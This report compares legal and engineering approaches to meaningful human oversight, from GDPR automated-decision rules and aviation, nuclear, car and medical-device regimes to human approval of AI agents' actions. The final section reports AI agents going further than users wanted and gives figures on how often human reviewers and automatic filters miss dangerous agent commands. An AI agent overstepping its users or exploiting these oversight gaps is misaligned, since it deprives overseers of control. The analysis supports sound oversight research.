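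In another example, an assessor interviews a job applicant and concludes that he lacks leadership qualities, but a tool has given him a 9 for leadership based on his cover letter. The assessor may start to doubt herself because a number is easier to defend than an impression. The authority also describes an intermediary that tells its assessors not to decide in favour of insurance customers too often. Such an instruction can prevent meaningful involvement even if the assessors have the competence and information they need.

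Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published the final version of its guidance in July 2025. In the accompanying release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), it warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome. The draft states that it is not a checklist, and the final version is also guidance, so an employer can't tell from it exactly how many minutes per application are enough.

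The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act lets the government specify by regulation which arrangements count as meaningful involvement, but it doesn't list what a reviewer must know or do.

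Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. British organisations may now make most fully automated decisions, with tighter limits on those involving sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. So if a British employer's recruiter only clicks "accept", the employer usually has to give the accountant these safeguards, whereas in the EU the rejection itself can be unlawful.

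Under the UK ICO's guidance on AI, which predates the Act, reviewers have to weigh up and interpret the AI's recommendation, consider all the input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. The ICO also expects organisations to monitor how often reviewers accept or reject the AI's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the output and can't show that they genuinely assessed it, the ICO may regard their decisions as solely automated.

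California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a human knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business must notify people before using the technology, explain on request how it used the output, and in many cases let them opt out.

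| Criterion | EU guidelines | Dutch guidance | UK regulator's guidance | California's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Competence to change the decision | Competence and training | Competence; ability to interpret the output | Must know how to interpret and use the output |
| Authority | Yes | Yes | Yes, including to go against the output | Yes |
| Time | Not part of the core test | Timing and workload are separate topics | Not part of the core test | Not in the definition |
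| Other information | All relevant data | Room to add facts the algorithm lacks | All input data and additional factors | Any other relevant information |
| Evidence of overrides | Record the degree and stage of involvement | Testing and monitoring | Monitor how often and why reviewers disagree | Not in the definition |

All four require authority and access to other information. Time gets much less attention, although a recruiter with 84 seconds per file can hardly use either. A regulator could still argue that nobody can "review and analyse" an application in the time it takes to click. California's wording suits that argument quite well because it describes what the person has to do.

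California and EU law would probably treat a bank like the one in the SCHUFA case differently. Suppose a loan officer understands the score, reads the customer's file and may overrule the score, but follows it in almost every case. Her work seems to satisfy California's definition, so the state's rules wouldn't apply. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the score could still be an automated decision. An earlier California draft was closer to the European position because it also covered technology that was a key factor in a human's decision, but the regulator dropped that part in 2025. The state's separate rules on employment discrimination, in force since October 2025, do cover tools that only help a human decide.

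### What an override rate can prove

A record of overrides is easy to misread, even though it looks like the most objective evidence on this list. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations with 50 errors, a perfect reviewer would override 5% of the recommendations. A reviewer who picked 5% at random would have the same override rate, but she would correct only two or three errors and create about 47 new ones.

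An override rate of zero is more informative if the tool is known to make mistakes. A recruiter who accepts all 1,000 recommendations has missed all 50 errors, and a court can reasonably ask what she was contributing, regardless of her job description. But an employer that knows regulators count overrides might encourage a few harmless ones. Individual cases are harder to fake, because the file should show what the reviewer noticed and why it changed her mind. The Amsterdam judges were looking for such examples.

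### A possible change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new text would list the situations in which fully automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting with a right not to be subject to them. It would also state that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the change. The proposal is separate from the amendment that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

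The sentence about contracts matters most for hiring. Under the 2018 guidelines, automated shortlisting may be necessary for an employer with tens of thousands of applications. An employer with 300 applications would struggle to argue this today, because a recruiter could read them in a few days. Under the proposed wording, the recruiter's ability to do so would no longer be enough to show that automation was unnecessary. The employer would still have to show that the automated decision was necessary for the contract in some other sense, and to provide human intervention if the accountant asked for it.

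### Taking part and being able to correct

Baum and Laux use their distinction between a person in the loop and a person on the loop to compare Article 22 of the GDPR with Article 14 of the AI Act. Article 22, as worded, concerns whether a human was present in the decision, while Article 14 concerns whether the human overseer was effective.

Applied to the ranking tool, the two articles can give different answers:

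| Arrangement | Did a person take part? | Could a person correct the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Screen A, 84 seconds per file, nearly every score accepted | Formally yes, but perhaps only as a token | Doubtful, since she has a control but little time |
| Screen B, ten minutes per file | Yes | Probably |
| Automatic rejection after 48 hours; a trained recruiter gets specific warnings and has time to act | Not in the rejections she leaves alone | Quite possibly |
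| Automatic rejection after 48 hours; the recruiter is ill | No | No |

The accountant might well be safer under the third arrangement than under the first, because a warning that the tool couldn't read her diploma would send her file to someone with time to deal with it. But the third arrangement clearly produces solely automated decisions, so the employer would need an exception under Article 22. To avoid this, the employer could move the recruiter back to Screen A, where the recruiter's click would make the process look more human even though it would be worse at catching errors.

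In practice the two tests are closer than their wording suggests. Data protection authorities already require the reviewer to have authority and competence and to consider the relevant facts, and a person needs all of these to correct a result. The tests still differ in that Article 22 concerns how an individual decision was made, while Article 14 concerns what the product allows an overseer to do. Article 22 also applies now, but the AI Act's duties for hiring tools don't yet.

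Using human presence as the dividing line also creates a loophole. Unless a regulator looked more closely, a nominal reviewer could be enough to take away the accountant's rights to contest the decision and to learn the logic behind it. She could still demand a copy of her data and have a false entry about her education corrected, so Wilson and colleagues go too far when they argue that people whose cases involve some human input may end up with no GDPR protection at all.

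### A workflow written by a lawsuit

In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition software had matched a blurry image from a security camera to his old driving licence photo. Police then showed a security contractor a set of photos that included his. She had seen the theft only on the recording. She picked Williams, and a magistrate approved the arrest warrant. He spent about 30 hours in custody for a crime he hadn't committed.

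A rule that only required human involvement would not have helped Williams, because several people had taken part in the decision. The software had put him in the photo line-up because he resembled the man on the recording, so anyone comparing the photos with that recording was likely to pick him. The line-up was therefore not an independent check, although it looked like one.

Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union and a law clinic at the University of Michigan. In the settlement of June 2024, Detroit paid him $300,000 and accepted rules on how its police may use a match:

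- Police may not arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result, or because of a line-up that directly follows one.
- They need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime before they put him in a line-up.
- Officers receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must review its cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

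A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. Its rules are in one respect more precise than the two-person check in Article 14, which doesn't require any evidence beyond the two faces being compared. Detroit's police need a different kind of evidence, such as a phone record or a witness who saw the suspect's car, so the second check is less likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

The lawsuit could produce such a specific rule because it exposed one particular failure. A legislator writing about face recognition in general might never have thought to address the line-up. The review of old cases may also find other people the same procedure harmed, which a design rule for new software can't do.

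### Who gets to court

Judges can examine the whole arrangement after it has been in use. They can order a company to produce its protocols, staffing records and correspondence, and can consider the screen and the workload together. They can also reject an arrangement that nobody foresaw, such as one in which a credit agency and a bank each leave the explanation to the other.

The drawback is that these cases take years. OQ complained to the German regulator in October 2018, and the EU's top court ruled more than five years later. French drivers complained about Uber in 2020, and the fine came in 2026. Williams waited almost four and a half years for his settlement. While he waited, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking in 2023 after another false match.

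These claimants also knew that something had happened to them. A driver notices when the app locks him out, and the Amsterdam drivers had a union's support. The accountant receives a rejection email and may assume that a better candidate got the interview. Even if she learns that the employer used a tool, one lost interview may not be worth a lawyer's fee. A regulator could investigate without a complaint, but the Uber investigation, which led to one of the largest fines under the GDPR, began with one from 171 drivers.

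Judgments also give designers little guidance. The Amsterdam court found Uber's evidence inadequate without needing to decide what review would have been good enough, and nobody in the case had to measure how many false fraud signals the Kraków team caught. An employer can learn from the ruling to keep better records and to speak to people before deciding against them, but not whether to show the application before the score. The Detroit settlement prescribes steps, but it binds only one city's police. Another department can buy the same software and take its matches straight to a photo line-up, unless its own rules or its state's law forbid it.

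## What has happened where law already specifies the operator's controls?

Detroit's settlement binds one police force, but makers of aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and medical devices work under general rules about what an operator must be able to see and do. Some of these rules are more than 40 years old. There is a record of accidents, simulator tests and recalls under these rules, and there can't be one for the AI Act before its duties start.

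### Cockpit alerts and the 737 MAX

US law regulates the cockpit of a large aircraft mostly by the results its design must achieve. Section 25.1302 of the federal aviation rules, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* (eCFR), requires the manufacturer to show that trained crews can safely perform every task the equipment is for. The design must "enable the flightcrew to intervene in a manner appropriate to the task". It must also help crews manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make in service, though not reckless or malicious ones. For a ranking tool, a similar rule might require a way to reopen the accountant's file after a mistaken click.

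The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies US aircraft, has a companion rule for alerts. *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) requires alerts to be "readily and easily detectable and intelligible", including when several arrive at once. Like its companion, this requirement specifies a result, but the section also prescribes features. It ranks warnings, which need an immediate response, above cautions and requires different colours for the two.

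Aircraft manufacturers typically show compliance by describing each light or its electronic equivalent, according to the US Department of Transportation (DOT, 2013). They may also have to demonstrate likely combinations of alerts in a laboratory, in a simulator or in flight. Authorities have harmonised the text of the alerting rule, but the European regulator EASA reports significant differences in how they interpret it.

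The 737 MAX crashes exposed a weakness in this system. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pitched too steeply against the airflow. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor in use gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The two crashes killed 346 people.

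*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes how Boeing considered the possibility that MCAS would activate by mistake and move the stabiliser, the part of the tail it controlled. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement, counter it at once and follow a memorised procedure. It then put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have.

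But Boeing didn't simulate the broken sensor. On the real flights, the same false reading also shook the captain's control column and set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit didn't match. The pilots had to work out which of several problems to deal with first, while the test pilots had faced only one. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew countered all but the last few movements.

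The assumption about pilots also affected how safe the equipment had to be. Because Boeing expected pilots to respond quickly, it classed the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and carries weaker equipment requirements. An AI provider could make the same mistake by assuming that a recruiter will catch the ranking tool's errors, and then investing less in the tool.

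The alerting rule already mentioned multiple alerts, so better wording alone wouldn't have solved the problem. Part of the cause was that the FAA's guidance let manufacturers assume, when proving compliance, that pilots would respond appropriately, and didn't clearly explain how to account for several alerts at once. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the FAA had excused the MAX from parts of the 2010 alerting rule because Boeing had derived the plane from an older 737. The AI Act's exemption for existing systems creates a similar risk of carrying an old interface into a new product.

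Giving pilots more information didn't prevent the second crash. After the first crash, the FAA ordered new details added to the flight manual about the signs of a false sensor reading and the procedure to follow. The Ethiopian crew appear to have used the cutout switches the procedure called for, but the plane was already badly out of trim, and they later seem to have switched the electric trim back on. The eventual redesign made MCAS compare two sensors and limited how often it could act, so safety depended less on the pilots.

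The NTSB made seven recommendations, including one for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots. A joint FAA-industry study had already found in 2002 that such methods were lacking. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which pushed the FAA towards realistic assumptions about pilots' response times. After two years, the Act also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners without an alerting system that helps crews prioritise. Congress later exempted two further MAX versions from that deadline in return for other safety improvements.

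### Control rooms after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, so the operators thought the valve had closed. The presidential commission on the accident found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

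The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded with both precise and general rules. One precise rule requires "direct indication of relief and safety valve position (open or closed)" in the control room. It prescribes a design feature that an inspector can check in minutes. The rule works because the accident had shown exactly which information was missing.

The equivalent for the ranking tool would be a display of what it had read from each application. A green tick beside "education" might mean only that the tool had processed the field, just as the light at Three Mile Island meant only that the system had sent a signal.

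The more general NRC rule requires "a control room design that reflects state-of-the-art human factor principles". The applicant must submit the design before committing to build the panels, when changes are still fairly cheap. NRC staff assess it with a review model, NUREG-0711, whose 2012 edition has 12 elements. These start with planning and a review of problems at earlier plants. The applicant then works out which tasks to give to people and which to automation, how many staff the plant needs and what each task involves. It bases the displays, procedures and training on that analysis.

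Late in the process, operator crews run the plant in a full simulator, including during simulated accidents. The NRC calls this integrated system validation because it tests the equipment, procedures and people together. The applicant must also plan how to monitor human performance once the plant is running. The NRC mainly regulates the applicant's process, but the validation tests results. The NRC also treats staffing as part of the design, so an applicant couldn't leave a problem like the recruiter's 84 seconds per file to someone else.

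The evidence that it works is encouraging but weak. No US commercial reactor has suffered another core meltdown, but the industry also improved its training, maintenance and equipment after 1979, and meltdowns are too rare for a useful comparison. Confusing panels also didn't disappear at once. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1985, an operator trying to start emergency cooling pressed the wrong two buttons and cut off the emergency water supply to both steam generators. The crew recovered in time. Few plants have both gone through the full modern review and entered service, so most of the support for it comes from simulator tests and the plausibility of the method.

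### Drivers who passed the attention check

Aircraft and nuclear operators are professionals, but anyone with a driving licence can take on a similar job in a partially automated car. The car steers, brakes and accelerates, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when the system fails.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, sets conditions for approving these systems, which it calls "Driver Control Assistance Systems", in the countries that apply it. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to issue escalating warnings, and it limits how long the driver may look away. These are mostly rules about features, and an approval authority checks the manufacturer's documents and tests before the car goes on sale.

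The United States has no equivalent standard for driver monitoring, and its carmakers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can act when it finds "a defect related to motor vehicle safety". This power is closer to liability than to the other kinds of rule because NHTSA usually steps in after people have been hurt, although the result is a recall instead of damages.

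Tesla's Autopilot was a test of this approach. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, killing 14 people. For 109 of these crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it. In 82% of the incidents for which they could tell how the driver reacted, the driver braked less than one second before impact or not at all.

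These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for engagement. Autopilot also discouraged them from correcting the steering, because it resisted manual corrections and switched off when a driver made one. The other systems NHTSA tested paused during a correction and then resumed. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concludes that combining a weak engagement system with permissive automation left a "critical safety gap" and led to foreseeable misuse. An employer could create the same combination by giving recruiters a tool that handles nearly everything and checking only that they are logged in.

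The figures don't show that Autopilot crashed more often than other systems. NHTSA lacked reliable data on crash rates, partly because Tesla's cars didn't report every crash. The agency relied instead on the details of individual crashes, which were enough to show that drivers were missing hazards they had time to see.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent warnings and other controls. By January 2026 the update had reached 98.8% of them, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few physical recalls could reach so many cars, and a regulator could also use a software update to change a recruiting screen.

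It is unclear whether the update made drivers more attentive. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) opened a new investigation after 20 crashes in updated cars. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that NHTSA's testers found the update did not change when the warnings began if the cabin camera was covered. This shows how a driver could get around part of the update, though it doesn't prove that the update failed under normal conditions.

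NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a conclusion by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began. In September, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the transport secretary about 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Some of the drivers may have been using Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system. The videos don't show how common sleeping at the wheel is, but they suggest that a driver can still fall asleep without the system preventing it.

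### What a glance can prove

Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on certain highways, uses a camera to follow the driver's eyes, which should be better than a sensor in the steering wheel. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two 2024 crashes in which BlueCruise cars hit stationary vehicles and killed three people.

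Ford's system warned drivers when they looked away from the road for five seconds straight. In the last five seconds before a crash in San Antonio, the driver looked at the navigation screen for four seconds and at the road for one, in three glances each long enough to reset the timer. Over the last 30 seconds, he looked away for 14 to 20 seconds.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates car safety, gives top marks only to systems that also detect repeated short distractions. Its protocol looks for a total of ten seconds spent looking away from the road within any 30-second period, and the driver has to look ahead for two seconds to reset the count. Such a system would probably have warned the San Antonio driver more often. It might not have saved the other driver, because he had already received two warnings in the last half-minute and still did not notice the stopped car.

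In Philadelphia, the camera recorded a driver who seemed to be looking straight ahead. She was drunk and speeding, and probably using a phone resting on top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated her position with another driver, Ford's system classified his gaze at the phone as attention to the road. Ford replied that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). Both can be true, because a monitor can work as its maker intended and still measure the wrong thing.

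A law for hiring tools could easily repeat this mistake. If it required the recruiter to open every application before rejecting anyone, the software could check that she did, but a recruiter in a hurry would soon learn to open and close each file, much as the driver's brief glances reset the timer. Counting how long each file stayed open would be harder to cheat, but she could still leave a file open without paying attention to it.

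The UN rules are moving towards relying more on monitoring the driver's gaze. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises an April proposal to allow more manoeuvres that the car starts itself and fewer requests to hold the wheel, with stronger driver monitoring, physical tests and monitoring of cars in service. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* criticises changes of this kind for putting the marketing of new features first. Norway welcomed the better driver monitoring but worried that the systems were getting too close to automated driving, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. The Philadelphia crash supports the critics' concern, although a stricter test for phone use could address that failure.

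### Testing medical devices on their users

Medical device makers must consider user error before they sell a device. In the EU, they must "reduce as far as possible the risks related to the ergonomic features" of the device. The rule specifies a result, and manufacturers usually meet it by following a process standard, IEC 62366-1. The standard requires them to identify who will use the device, where it could go wrong and which mistakes could cause harm, and then to test the finished interface.

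US law long required "testing of production units under actual or simulated use conditions". In February 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced that text with a rule based on the international standard ISO 13485, which also requires manufacturers to validate their designs. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors says that test participants should represent the real users, work in realistic conditions and attempt every task in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Testers should watch for mistakes and near misses, and then ask the participants what caused them.

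The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If a design leads a share p of users to make a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of n independent participants makes it is:

1 - (1 - p)^n

With 15 participants, the test has a 96% chance of revealing a mistake that one user in five would make. The chance falls to 79% for a mistake that one in ten would make, and to 54% for one in twenty. The test can therefore find serious design problems, but it can't rule out rare mistakes or estimate a hit rate precisely.

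Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the bloodstream, show both the value of such tests and the limits of requiring them. Lin, Vicente and Doyle redesigned the screen of a commercial pain-relief pump around nurses' tasks, and in a 2001 experiment nurses made fewer mistakes with the new screen than with the original. Yet the FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009, when manufacturers already had a general duty to validate their designs. The agency traced many of the problems to faulty software and confusing screens, and later asked manufacturers for more specific evidence from users.

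A standard usability test also differs from an oversight test because it mostly measures whether a nurse can enter the right dose on a working pump, while the accountant needs a recruiter who notices when the tool doesn't work. Testers can cover this by including wrong outputs among the tasks, but a rule that requires only "usability testing" lets the provider omit them.

### When the reader's independence decides whether a device rule applies

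A 2016 US law exempts some software that advises doctors from medical device regulation. One condition is that the doctor can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software doesn't analyse medical images, so the exemption doesn't cover the tools in the experiments with radiologists.

The American approach differs from the EU's draft guidelines on high-risk AI, under which adding a human doesn't change a tool's classification. The American approach gives a provider a strong reason to show the evidence behind its advice, but also a reason to claim that doctors can check advice they will in practice just accept.

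The FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support warned that automation bias may be more likely when software gives a single answer or when a decision is urgent. It also recommended that software flag missing or unexpected patient data.

The FDA's revised guidance of January 2026 relaxed the position on software that offers only one recommendation. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against such software, as long as only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Urgency still counts against an exemption, because a doctor who must act immediately has no time to examine the basis for the advice.

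One reasonable argument for the change is that listing three treatments when only one makes sense could mislead a doctor without helping her spot a mistake in that one. But the exemption now depends more heavily on whether she can review the basis for a recommendation, and a provider of exempt software doesn't have to submit a test of that to the FDA. The experiments on explanations give little reason to assume that she will find errors just because the screen shows the reasoning.

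### Would this work for hiring, credit or benefits?

The four regimes had advantages that a regulator of hiring tools would mostly lack:

| | Aircraft and nuclear plants | Cars | Medical devices | Hiring, credit and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's training | Licensed, with regular simulator sessions | Ordinary licence | Often a licensed professional, sometimes the patient | Varies; usually no licence |
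| Visibility of failure | High when there is an accident | High when there is a crash | Mixed | Low |
| Independent investigation | Established | Only some crashes | Limited | Rare |
| Known correct answer | Often | Usually | Often, sometimes late | Best for benefits with clear legal criteria |
| Regulator's task | Few manufacturers, detailed review | Approval in Europe, recalls in the US | Many products, review varies with risk | Many providers, often assessing themselves |

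Pilots and reactor operators practise rare failures in simulators. If they can still misread a crowded panel, a recruiter with an hour of training probably needs a simpler screen and more explicit warnings than they do. The interface is therefore more important in hiring, but results from trained crews may also overstate how well a recruiter would do with a similar display.

The difference in visibility is harder to overcome. A crash leaves wreckage and usually a recording, while the accountant gets an email that looks like any other rejection. Even with cars, regulators miss a good deal. The NTSB found that Ford had learned of one of the BlueCruise crashes from a message board and of the other from the NTSB's own inquiry. Tesla accounted for about 85% of the reported US crashes involving partial automation from mid-2021 to the end of 2025, probably in large part because its cars report crashes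 automatically. A hiring regulator that counted complaints would similarly learn most about the employers that keep the best records.

Investigators also need independence. In testimony on the MAX, the NTSB told the US Senate that it is "not a regulatory agency" and doesn't certify equipment. It could therefore criticise both Boeing and the FAA without defending an approval of its own. But it can't force anyone to act. It asked for standard crash data from automated vehicles in 2017 and for driver-monitoring standards in 2020, and in 2026 it was still asking for binding rules on both.

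The right answer is easier to establish for some office decisions than for others. If a benefits rule grants a payment to anyone below a certain income, an examiner can plant a file with a misread payslip and know what the official should do. A lender can do the same with a misread income, but it won't learn whether a rejected borrower would have repaid the loan. Hiring decisions are often less clear-cut than either.

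### The case for borrowing, and the case against

The MAX is the best argument for borrowing from these regimes. A provider that relies on recruiters to catch its tool's mistakes should have to write down that assumption and test it under the conditions in which the tool will fail. For the ranking tool, this means a full queue, a realistic time limit and a wrong score that looks as certain as the others. Testing recruiters with one obviously wrong score on an otherwise empty screen would repeat Boeing's mistake.

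Such a test doesn't have to be expensive. Fifteen recruiters could work through a queue with a few unread diplomas and then explain why they missed any. If most never opened the file, the provider would know that Screen A needed changing. A provider with hundreds of customers could spread the cost among them, and the test would protect far more applicants than one lawsuit.

Regulators could also copy aviation's practice of turning a known failure into a narrow rule. For example, they could require a tool to disclose when it couldn't read part of an application, without first settling on a theory of good oversight. Finding such failures takes incident reports and investigators, so this approach would need public money.

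Copying the approval process is much harder to justify. The NRC can spend years on each control room because there are few of them and a mistake could contaminate a region. A regulator that gave every hiring tool the same attention would either need an enormous staff or create a queue that only large providers had the money to wait out. Even the FAA, with far fewer products to certify, relied on Boeing to do the safety assessment. An overstretched AI regulator would probably depend on providers even more, and its approval could give employers more confidence than the evidence warranted.

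Detailed rules can also preserve old designs. A cockpit may stay in service for decades, so a careful review stays useful for a long time, but manufacturers also have a reason to keep an outdated design rather than get a new one certified. AI providers may update their models every few months. Requiring a new approval for each update might lead them to leave a known fault in place, but if no update needed approval, the product would soon differ from the one that was tested.

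The FDA lets manufacturers of AI medical devices submit a plan that lists future changes and the tests they will run for each, and then make those changes without a new application. A provider of hiring software could similarly commit to rerunning its test on recruiters whenever it changes the model or the order of information on the screen. But the plan would cover only changes the provider controls. An employer that cut the time per application from ten minutes to 84 seconds would invalidate the test results without changing the software.

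## What changes when one person oversees many systems or fast-acting agents?

In a test at 84 seconds per application, the recruiter still reviews each decision before it takes effect. That may no longer happen if the employer replaces the ranking tool with an AI agent, a system that carries out a task by taking many actions on its own. A hiring agent might open applications, look up qualifications, write to applicants, book interviews and send rejections without waiting for the recruiter's approval.

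Suppose an agent takes 400 actions an hour and each needs 20 seconds of review. Every hour the agent runs would then require about two hours and 13 minutes of review, so two people working without a break couldn't keep up.

A filter, typically a second AI model that checks each action, can reduce the load. If it sends the recruiter only 2% of the actions, she has eight to review each hour, which takes her under three minutes. But if the filter flags 90% of harmful actions and she catches 60% of those, together they stop only 54% (0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54).

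Over ten hours the agent takes 4,000 actions. If ten of them are harmful, the recruiter sees 80 flagged actions, nine of them harmful, and stops five or six. A filter that blocked everything it flagged would stop all nine, along with 71 harmless actions. The recruiter can't catch more than the 90% of harmful actions that the filter flags. Her review releases harmless actions, but it also lets through three or four harmful ones. That trade makes sense if blocking a harmless action is disruptive, but an agent can often try another way.

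### What the overseer sees, and what she misses

Designers can put the person at different points in the agent's work:

| Design | What the overseer sees | Which errors escape |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | One step, just before it happens | Harm that emerges only across many steps; steps she approves out of habit |
| Approval of a plan | The intended steps, before work starts | Departures from the plan; mistakes in details the plan leaves out |
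| Approval of irreversible steps | Only steps such as sending a rejection | Earlier mistakes that make the final step look reasonable |
| Alerts | Actions that match a warning sign | Errors that nobody thought to look for |
| Sampling | A random share of the actions | Most individual errors |
| Review afterwards | The finished result, perhaps with a log | Harm already done; side effects that the result doesn't show |

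The mistake in the accountant's case occurs when the agent reads her application and records that she has no degree. That step looks routine in a stream of 400 actions an hour. The plan, "score all applicants and reject those below 40", also looks fine. Requiring approval for irreversible steps would stop the agent before it sent the rejection, but the recruiter would need to see the diploma next to the email to catch the mistake.

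A 5% sample would probably miss the accountant. But if the agent misread 30 foreign diplomas, the sample would have a nearly 80% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling is therefore much better at finding a recurring fault than at protecting any one applicant.

Approving only irreversible steps takes little time if they are rare. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of a February 2026 study by the AI company Anthropic, reports that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, which would be about three an hour here. A hiring agent would take more of them, since much of its job is writing to people.

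The content of the request matters as much as its timing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the users' files, which gave them too little information to judge it. A short command can run a script that the user never sees. "Send template 4 to applicant 212" would be just as unclear to the recruiter.

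*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the most informative displays, such as a summary of the plan or a comparison of a file before and after a change, come with the approvals that users see least often. But everyday approvals often show the raw command by default.

### How often people say yes

Most of the evidence comes from programmers, whose agents ask permission to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Like a low override rate, these figures don't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Some who reject a plan may only want to refine it,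 but users do seem to read plans more closely than commands.

Anthropic also tested people with seeded errors. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic filter blocked 89% of the same commands.

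The company also reported how far the two overlapped: people rejected only six commands that the filter would have allowed. This makes it possible to work out what different combinations would have stopped:

| Arrangement | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Person decides alone | 13.6% |
| Filter flags, person decides | 13.0% |
| Filter blocks alone | 89.0% |
| Either one can block | 89.6% |

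The second row assumes that people would treat a flagged command like any other request. That is probably too pessimistic, because a rare request with a specific warning stands out more than the fiftieth routine one. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic published no false alarm rate for them. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was justifying its decision to make the filter the default. Even so, the hit rate on clearly dangerous commands was only 13.6%, and the true rate could be much higher without making approval of each action look like a strong safeguard.

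The filter did somewhat worse on real cases. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the filter missed 17% of them. It also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a user who asks the agent to clean up proposed changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises against using the filter in place of careful human review for critical infrastructure.

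Independent surveys also suggest that people look less closely at actions than at results. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. A developer can check every line of the finished program without learning that the agent read a password file while writing it. Only 20% kept or audited a record of the agent's actions.

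Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more without close review. The data are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent all developers.

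Reviews done afterwards can also become less careful over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in reviewers' earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones, and their latest reviews contained 22% fewer comments than their first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. However, Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, and the agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

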